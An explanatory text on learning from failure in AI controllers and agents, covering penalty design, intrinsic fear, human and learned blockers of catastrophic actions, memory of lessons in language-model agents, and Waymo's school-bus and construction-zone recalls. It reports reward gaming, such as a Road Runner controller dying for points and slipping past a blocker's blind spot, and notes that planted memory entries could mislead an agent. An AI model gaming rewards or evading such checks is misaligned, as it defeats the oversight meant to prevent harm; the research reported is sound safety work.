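With random disturbances, a controller may have no sure way to avoid failure. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 per trip and has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on each trip, however carefully it drives. If the penalty for a crash is above 1 million, the robot's best policy is never to leave the depot, whereas in the deterministic theorem a penalty that is far too large does no harm. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to states that are safe against every disturbance, but warn that penalties may worsen performance if no such states exist.

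Randomness can also raise the penalty needed. Suppose a detour lowers the reward by 3 units. If the short route always ends in a crash and the detour never does, a penalty above 3 is enough. If the detour only reduces the chance of a crash from 10% to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 60.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a general formula for tasks without discounting. When the task is long or hard to control, the size of the penalty is

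(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C,

where D is the longest expected time before a run ends and C measures how much the choice of controller affects the chance of failure. The formula works only if C ignores pairs of controllers that are equally safe. Otherwise, two safe routes to the same goal would make C zero. Because D and C are hard to measure, their program estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has met during training.

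Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot failed much less often than it did with three standard methods, including two that treat safety as a separate constraint, but it also earned less reward. In a smaller grid world, the program learned larger penalties as its movements became more random. The method treats all failures as equally bad. They suggest smaller penalties for milder failures, but note that the robot would then pass closer to the hazards that cause them.

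Penalties also work poorly when designers want to allow a fixed rate of risk. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a safe action gives no reward, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The designers allow the risky action 10% of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the optimal controller always chooses the risky action, and if it is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so even a controller that always fails counts as optimal.

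*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) presents a method that limits the probability of failure directly. The method extends the system's state with a record of whether the run has stayed safe, so the controller can take past safety into account without storing the whole history. This suits cases where zero risk is impossible, but limiting how often failures happen does not make them less severe.

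### Neural networks and numerical errors

The theorem treats each state's value separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters to compute all the values. For the longer fall from the shelf, a penalty of 400 makes the value drop from −0.99 to about −19 at the ledge. A network that smooths out this drop may give safe positions near the ledge values that are too low, which keeps the robot away from them. It may also give the first part of the fall values that are too high, which can make the robot drive off the shelf. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety for such controllers.

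In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) give a partial answer for systems that move smoothly and without randomness. Their penalty grows with distance outside the permitted region, up to a cap, and they divide it by a small number ε to make it stronger. As ε shrinks, the penalised values approach those of the problem with a strict limit. But at any fixed ε, the system may still leave the region for a while.

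Kim and colleagues also analyse an error from computing on a grid, which can carry the simulated system across the boundary even when the controller steers inwards. They show that this error adds a cost of at most a constant times h/ε, where h is the grid spacing, so a stronger penalty needs a finer grid. If the network's errors meet further conditions, its values converge to the correct ones. The proof assumes that at every point of the boundary, some action leads back inside, so it does not cover a system that can no longer avoid failure.

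Some learning methods, such as SAC, which is used in *How to Brake?*, add randomness to the controller's actions, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty makes such a controller completely safe, because it always has some chance of taking any action, including an unsafe one. A large enough penalty does make the controller's most likely action safe, though the penalty must be larger at higher temperatures. Engineers can therefore train with the randomness and have the controller always take its most likely action after training.

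The randomness can also make the final controller more robust. In one test, the reward favoured leaning a pendulum towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and falling past 90 degrees brought a penalty of 90. Controllers trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random changes to their commands, even though their training had included no such changes.

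*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a safety value that limits how much the task value can count. The program learns both values together. The limit prevents a large task reward from making up for poor safety, which can happen when a penalty is too small. The program also trains against disturbances chosen to do the most damage. In tests with neural networks, it had almost no safety violations, but the proofs cover only systems with a finite number of states and actions. The safety value is itself discounted, so using it to rank unavoidable crashes could bring back the preference for delaying them.

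### Too much caution during training

A penalty that is harmless in theory can still prevent a controller from learning. A robot that loses 1,000 points for each fall in its first few attempts at walking may learn to stand still before it discovers that walking earns reward. In a second experiment in *Viability of Future Actions*, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, with a penalty of 500 for leaving its healthy range of states. At higher temperatures, some of the trained controllers stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

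*CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty coefficients make training updates more erratic, because a few rare failures can dominate them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same trade-off in their grid world, where small penalties led to unsafe behaviour and large ones slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest penalty that works, even though any larger one would also work in theory. Engineers can rarely calculate this penalty, but they can start with a low one and raise it during training until the failures stop.

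As a controller gets better at staying safe, it also gets less practice at reducing harm, because it enters fewer states from which failure is unavoidable. SafeFall's training avoided this problem by starting practice runs from recorded falls.

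## Keeping past failures in memory

A controller that has learned to avoid a failure may later forget how and fail again. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when training continues on newer data. For example, once a robot has learned to stay away from a ledge, its recent experience contains no falls, and its estimates for positions near the ledge can drift until it drives off again.

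*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studied this cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the controller normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on a replay buffer, a store of past steps. If the buffer holds only recent steps, old failures eventually drop out, and if it holds every step, they become a tiny share of the data. Suppose a robot falls 100 times early in training and then completes 100 million steps without a fall. A random batch of 32 drawn from all those steps will include a fall only about once in 31,000 updates.

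In a neural network, states share parameters, so training on safe states also changes the estimates for dangerous ones. A table with a separate entry for each state would not have this problem, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a toy game, Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope between positions 0 and 1, moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it moves past either end, it falls and the game ends. A safe controller only has to go left when the player is high on the slope and right when it is low. The DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it went back to moving right in every position. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so without recent falls in the data, moving right always looks better.

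### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' solution, intrinsic fear, keeps the states that led to failures in a separate store, where newer experience cannot push them out. A second network, the fear model, learns to recognise danger from this store:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the program adds the last k states before it to a "danger" buffer and the earlier states of that run to a "safe" buffer. The number k is the fear radius.
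2. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps.
3. When the DQN learns the value of an action, the program subtracts λ × F(s′), where s′ is the next state and λ is the fear factor.
4. The program raises λ gradually from zero, which makes training more stable.

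In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per turn. Even a fear output of 0.1 therefore produced a penalty equal to the reward from four turns at the top of the slope. Every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games.

F overstates the risk when danger is rare, because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer. Suppose 0.1% of all states precede a catastrophe, and a particular state is equally common in both buffers. The fear model will learn to output 0.5 for that state, although the real risk is 0.1%. That may be acceptable for a training penalty, but a system that used F as the probability in the handover rule would switch to its protective controller far too often.

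The fear radius has to reach back past the point where failure becomes unavoidable. Lipton and colleagues first used a short radius in Cart-Pole, a task where a moving cart balances a pole. Some learners survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the runs that kept failing, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. They then increased the radius to 20.

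For a car travelling at 15 m/s and making ten decisions a second, a radius of five steps covers only the last 7.5 m before an obstacle. The car needs 16.1 m to stop, so every state in the danger buffer would be unviable. A radius of 20 steps would also include states between 16.1 m and 30 m away, from which the car can still stop. But too large a radius marks harmless states as dangerous. An early controller may crash 20 steps after a state that a better one would handle easily, and that state stays in the buffer.

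Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much this caution can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best controller is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, the average reward per step falls by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. The limit is of little use for tasks that often require passing close to danger, such as driving past cyclists.

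They then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear reduced deaths and raised the score. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the version with intrinsic fear learned to play. In Seaquest, the score rose but the death rate stayed about the same, possibly because the controller had learned to trade lives for points. In the toy games, simply replaying catastrophes more often did no better than the ordinary DQN. These are early results from one family of learning methods, but other researchers found the same forgetting in a different family.

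### Blocking catastrophic actions

Intrinsic fear learns from catastrophes that have already happened. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a controller without causing any. A person watched the controller play slowed-down Atari games, blocked each action that was about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The program penalised the controller for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of the training.

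The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For comparison, another controller received penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked it from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, it never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a game.

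Saunders and colleagues used Pong to look for the reason. Even after the controller mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between about one in a billion and three in ten. The cause could have been forgetting or the randomness that this learning method adds to the choice of actions. To separate the two, they switched off learning and randomness in turn and counted the catastrophic actions that the Blocker intercepted.

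| Attempted catastrophes per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. This strongly suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Engineers could therefore stop training once a controller is safe, but they would be left with whichever version they had at that moment, and if they stopped while the probability was 0.3, it would stay dangerous. Stopping would also prevent the controller from learning from new failures.

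The Blocker avoids this problem because it is a separate network that does not change while the controller learns. Each blocked attempt also penalizes the controller again without causing harm. The Pong Blocker worked with other controllers too, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

When failure brings a reward, a controller can find gaps in a memory of failures through ordinary trial and error. This happened in the game Road Runner, where players can score more by dying at a precise moment and repeating part of the first level. After 16 million frames, a controller learned to wait in the top corner of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without a Blocker. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average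 death rate by a factor of 20.

The method also takes a lot of human time. The time needed is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. As a controller improves, someone has to watch it for longer to collect examples of failure. Once the Pong controller had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

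Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the controller could avoid at the last moment. When a failure becomes unavoidable much earlier, the person has to recognise the danger before then, which requires a better understanding of the task.

### Dangers the controller has not met

A system can use its memory of failures to anticipate a new one only if the new failure resembles an earlier one or someone else has supplied an example. In *Trial without Error*, a person supplied this knowledge. Vehicles in a fleet can share records, so every car can learn from one car's crash.

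*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tested how few examples a controller needs. The controller received 38 short sequences of moves towards a danger and 38 of moves elsewhere. During training, a memory network compared the controller's recent movements with the dangerous sequences and imposed a penalty if the similarity exceeded a threshold. The test used a simulated pavement, with runs of at most 150 steps. Reaching the dangerous area ended the run, but the environment imposed no penalty.

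| Type of fear | Average steps per run | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Learned from single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Learned from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Learned from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Learned from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, the controller survived longer but almost never reached its goal. Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety, because the controller avoids anything that looks slightly like the examples. The high threshold let the controller take more risks, and its runs were shorter than with no fear. An earlier method that started from a known optimal controller earned 0.769.

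The controller that learned from single images did worst. It received a small penalty almost constantly, so ending the run early gave it a smaller total penalty than continuing. Discounted penalties create the opposite preference, for delay.

*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method trained without examples of danger. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, trained on ordinary driving. The network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes poorly, so a rising reconstruction error suggests that something new is ahead. When the program predicts that the error will pass a threshold, it takes control of the car for 30 time steps. It tries combinations of throttle, brakes and steering, and favours those that slow the rise in the error.

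In nine simulated scenes with an unfamiliar stationary obstacle, the method avoided 71% of collisions at 20 km/h, while random actions avoided 24%. At 30 km/h, the figures were 69% and 25%, but the researchers triggered the response by hand in those tests. The program detected obstacles about 8 m away on average. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 2.2 m from 20 km/h and 5 m from 30 km/h, so simply braking hard would probably have worked better. Maguire and colleagues do not report a comparison with hard braking.

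Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to danger. A harmless plastic bag may trigger the response because it is unfamiliar, while a familiar danger would not. The error drops once the car has turned enough for the obstacle to leave the camera's view, even if the car has not yet cleared it. The first time a failure occurs, a general protective action such as braking may therefore help more than searching for familiar scenes.

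### Written lessons

Agents based on language models can store failures as text instead of retraining after each one. *Reflexion* (2023) introduced this approach. After a failed attempt, the agent turns the feedback, which may be only "pass" or "fail", into a written summary. The program adds this summary to the model's context, the text it reads before its next attempt. The paper reports gains of 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of household tasks in a text-based game, 20% on reasoning questions and up to 11% on Python programming.

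New training cannot overwrite a written lesson, but the agent can still lose it. The Reflexion agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three lessons and discards the oldest to make room. A fourth mistake therefore removes the lesson from the first, much as new experience pushes old failures out of a replay buffer. Agents often cannot keep every lesson. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) found that their agent's full failure records and reflections from one benchmark would fill its context more than ten times over.

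Keeping a record of a failure can make an agent more likely to repeat it. Agents usually keep a failed command and its error message in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect in six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the context included the failure, the probability that a model would choose the command that had just failed from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, which the models tended to copy.

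Adding an instruction not to repeat the command did not reduce this tendency. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the record made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. The results show that how an agent records a failure can matter as much as whether it records the failure at all, though larger models may behave differently.

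### How often the same error returns

An agent can succeed more often and still repeat its old mistakes. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined 142 failures from a run of 500 tasks in which the agent added lessons as it went. It found that 115 of the failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five. The study counted two failures as related if a program rated their descriptions and diagnoses as similar enough, so some related failures may have had different causes. The count also does not show how many other failures the lessons prevented.

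*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) defines repeated errors more narrowly for agents that handle objects in simulation. It counts an error as repeated only if the agent's earlier experience made it avoidable. For example, it counts reopening a drawer the agent already knows is unusable, but not trying a different drawer.

Kansal and colleagues tested repetition more directly by giving an agent 185 tasks it had already failed. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. They compared plain retries with Self-Direction, in which the model reflects on its failure, writes up to 24 short training examples, and trains an adapter on them. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, here about 0.02% of the model's size. Each lesson has its own adapter and the original weights stay fixed, so a new lesson cannot overwrite an old one.

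Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the results were:

| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Solved all three times with plain retries | Solved all three times with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 101 | 7 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 44 | 6 | 7 |
| Claw-Eval (office tools) | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 18 | 35 |

In the paper's experiments, stored lessons nearly doubled the number of tasks that the agent solved every time. When the agent solved a previously failed task at the first of three encounters, the correction lasted until the third in 67.3% of cases with stored lessons, compared with 42.9% with plain retries. Of all 185 earlier failures, 150 still recurred at least once with stored lessons. Most of the improvement came from GAIA, and on Terminal-Bench it was a single task.

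Some lessons also helped with new tasks. Adapters from 28 failures on easier GAIA questions raised the success rate on 86 harder questions from 40.7% to 51.2%. Giving the unmodified agent a second try raised it only to 43%.

In normal use, however, Self-Direction first tries each task with the unmodified model and loads a stored lesson only after that attempt fails. This protects the model's existing skills and does little harm if the failure is a wrong answer, but the lesson comes too late if the failure is a deleted database.

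### Wrong lessons and corrupted records

An agent can draw several lessons from a single failure, and some of them are wrong. The agent that charged a customer twice after a lost confirmation might conclude that it should never retry a payment, and then let a subscription lapse the next time the network loses a request. Like the controller with the low fear threshold, it would avoid one failure by giving up useful actions. Reusing the idempotency key is a better lesson, but the agent cannot tell from the record of the double charge which lesson is right.

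Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested an agent on 30 tasks that involved using apps. It succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The agent clearly did better with correct rules than with incorrect ones. But the three-point drop from no rules to incorrect rules is only about one task, so it is weak evidence that incorrect rules are worse than none.

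The same kind of memory can help one model and harm another. ExpeL, a method that collects general rules from past attempts, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%. Reflexion, another memory method, improved both models on the same tasks, raising Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate to 87.3% and Llama-4-Scout's to 46.7%.

A correct lesson can also do harm when it is applied to the wrong task. Kansal and colleagues found that a model loaded with an adapter meant for a different task performed worse than the unmodified model. Their program therefore compares task descriptions before it chooses a lesson. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because tasks with similar descriptions can require different actions.

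A faulty rule may also return after it is deleted, because the agent can derive it again from stored records of runs that followed it. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often when it had retrieved the rule than when it had not. In most of six settings, rules derived from runs that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This association may not be causal, since difficult tasks could make both the old and the new rules look bad.

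An agent can instead store only records of its runs and their outcomes, derive advice from them for each new task when needed, and then discard the advice. In four comparisons, this worked better than keeping the advice. The largest difference in success rate was 54.7% against 26.7%, and the smallest was 96.0% against 92.7%. The tests measured success on new tasks, not whether the agent repeated particular errors. Stored runs can still contain the effects of bad advice.

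Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When another language model screened each new rule, the success rate of an agent that stored only rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding screened rules to the agent that normally discards its advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The records can be wrong too, like the mislabelled frames in Road Runner. Anyone who can write to an agent's memory could also plant a false lesson. Engineers can limit the damage by linking every lesson to the failure it came from and recording which lessons the agent used in each run. If a lesson turns out to be false, they can find the runs it influenced and recheck any rules derived from those runs.

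## Correcting a deployed system after an incident

A lesson stored in one agent's memory corrects only that agent. A company that runs thousands of cars on the same software has to find out what went wrong, change the software and install the change everywhere. The work usually follows these steps:

1. Someone notices the incident and reports it to people who can act on it.
2. Investigators reconstruct what happened from logs, video and witnesses.
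3. They look for the causes, including the reason earlier tests missed the problem.
4. Engineers change the software, or managers limit where and when it runs.
5. Engineers replay the incident with the new software, then test variations of it and ordinary situations that the change might affect.
6. The company installs the change, usually on a few machines first.
7. The company and outside observers watch for the same failure.

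A remedy is a change made to stop a failure from recurring. A later failure can count as a repeat if it has the same outcome or the same cause. A remedy aimed at one cause may work as intended while the outcome keeps recurring for other reasons. This may have happened at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

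Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a phone video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car passing such a bus while students were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened (NHTSA, 2025).

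More evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News (2026). The district documented 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) describes one in which, the district told Waymo, a student had just walked in front of the car and was still crossing the road. Atlanta's public schools knew of six cases.

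Some of the videos showed cars that slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on. Waymo explained this behaviour in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and move off to make room.

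The fault came from the combination of the old feature and the new predictions, so separate tests of each could have missed it. Waymo linked 12 police citations to this behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that period, or 1.2 million for each citation. The fault was so rare that a 100,000-mile road test of the August release would probably not have revealed it. A simulator could have placed a stopped bus in front of the car thousands of times, but only a test that continued after the car had stopped would have caught the fault.

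| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the behaviour while studying a rise in such events |
| 30 October | A company safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at certain hours |
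| 1 December | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

In the new software, Waymo corrected the order of two priorities so that staying still for a school bus ranked above avoiding an obstruction. It also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways.

Waymo finished installing the fix two weeks before it decided on a recall. It owned every affected car, so no customer had to bring one in. The recall mainly created a public record of the defect, the fix and the date by which the fix was installed. The regulator later used that date to separate incidents before the fix from those after it.

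Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last installation of the fix. Installing it in stages limited the damage an error in the fix could do, but cars kept the old behaviour until they received it. Waymo's last linked citation came on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended.

Waymo could have temporarily limited its driving during those weeks. Austin's school district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours, had a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo said that its software changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Waymo would have lost many rides by suspending service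 for eight hours each school day, but it would have prevented violations at those times, even from causes it had not yet found.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025) reports that the district counted five more incidents that month. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix.

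The 1 December incident cannot be explained that way, because every affected car had the new software by then. The district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) records this as Waymo's 20th citation of the school year. Waymo did not include the incident among the 12 citations in the recall filing nine days later, which suggests that the company attributed it to something else, but the filing gives no other cause.

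By mid-January 2026, the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had made the company's cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

That may be true, since many people also pass stopped buses. But a comparison with human drivers cannot show whether the remedy worked. A car could break the law less often than people do and still have the defect, or break the law for another reason after the defect is fixed.

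### Three causes with the same outcome

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented later incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

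While the car waited, another human driver passed the bus. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

Here the software had stopped the car and requested help, and the car drove on because the answer was wrong, so the priority described in the recall could have been working correctly. In Atlanta, by contrast, Waymo said the bus had blocked a driveway its car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

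| Incident | Reported cause | A change that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | The car could not see the signals | Assume that a stopped school bus is loading until the car has seen its signals |
| Austin, autumn 2025 | The software moved off to avoid blocking the bus | Give stopping for the bus priority |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant answered "No" | Check the answer before the car moves |

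The first two explanations come from Waymo, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the third incident. If the explanations are right, no single one of these changes would have prevented all three incidents.

Even the third row leaves several options. The question combined two others, since "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking them separately would make some mistakes easier to catch. The software could also keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. This would occasionally leave a car waiting behind a bus with a broken arm, a minor harm compared with driving past children.

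A second assistant would prevent fewer errors than it might seem, because some images would mislead both assistants. Suppose one assistant gives a wrong "No" in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, and half of these errors come from images so unclear that they would mislead anyone. A second assistant who had to confirm each "No" would repeat those errors, so about five in 1,000 encounters would remain. If the two assistants' errors were independent, a wrong "No" would get through only once in 10,000 encounters.

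Waymo also worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This is a sensible way to look for detection problems, which a change in priorities would not solve.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether Waymo's recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA (2026) refers to "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

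NHTSA intends to use the query to assess the remedy and, in words quoted by Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports." The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The software change may have worked on the cause it addressed if those incidents resemble the one of 12 January, but it did not work if the cars are still moving off to make room for the bus.

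The proportion of incidents that occurred after the remedy is also hard to interpret on its own. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so more incidents could have occurred after the fix even at a lower rate. Publicity may also have led more people to report incidents.

Still, the figures suggest that the Austin count leaves out many violations. Austin had documented 19 by 20 November 2025 and 24 by mid-January. If most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the remedy, the regulator must have learned of many from later months or other places.

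Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because Austin's buses carry cameras and the district had been issuing citations regularly. But a citation requires someone to record and pursue the violation, and Waymo's first known case did not lead to one. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, when fewer school buses run. Statistical analysis is needed to determine how many encounters without a violation would show that the remedy worked.

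### Construction zones

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in 2026. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. This time, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between cones. According to Waymo, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The measures taken after Phoenix had not prevented this. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

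Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has taken effective measures. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways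 after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the DMV said the incidents had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway service in its other markets.

The same outcome occurred again. It is unknown whether the cause was also the same, because the public accounts of the November incidents do not explain why the cars entered the closure.

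The two recalls also concern different kinds of fault. The school-bus behaviour appeared with a single release, so engineers could compare that release with the previous one. They could also have gone back to the older version, but would have lost the new release's other improvements. The construction-zone recall covers software dating back to March 2022, which suggests a long-standing weakness. There may be no earlier version that handled construction zones well, and engineers have to anticipate many layouts of cones, signs and closed ramps.

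### Fixing the event or the conditions behind it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that investigators often stop too early. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators each have to keep the system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their combined control is inadequate. If an investigation ends at a faulty line of code or a careless operator, the fix addresses only that event. The conditions that allowed it remain and can cause a different accident.

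Leveson's method of accident analysis, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), examines every level of control. For each controller, whether a person, an organisation or a program, investigators ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its actions seemed right at the time. An important part of this is the controller's "process model", its picture of the system it controls, because controllers often do harm when that picture is wrong.

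This approach connects school bus incidents that otherwise look unrelated. In the autumn cases, the software wrongly represented the car as an obstruction. In January, the remote assistant seems to have believed that the bus had no active signals. Both errors went uncaught because the car could move without independent confirmation that the bus had finished loading. Requiring that confirmation would address both causes, and possibly others that nobody has identified.

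Investigators using this method would also look beyond the car. They would ask why the tests of the August release missed its effect on school buses, what the remote assistant could see, how much time assistants have to answer, and who at Waymo could decide to suspend service. They would also compare the recalls, because both filings describe software that put a less important aim ahead of a more important one. If that pattern is real, correcting one pair of priorities after each incident will leave other misordered pairs to be discovered on the road. It would be better to change how Waymo sets and tests priorities in general.

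The main argument for narrow fixes is speed. Waymo's 12 linked citations came over about 50 days, and at that rate each further month of delay would have brought about seven more. Engineers can also test a small change more thoroughly and reverse it more easily. A broad redesign can introduce new faults, and the school-bus fault came from a change to the general prediction software.

Suppose a fleet commits two violations a week. A narrow fix takes two weeks and prevents 70% of them, while a redesign takes 26 weeks and prevents 90%.

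| Plan | Violations in the first year | Violations in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fix only | 34 | 65 |
| Redesign only | 57 | 68 |
| Narrow fix, then redesign | 24 | 34 |

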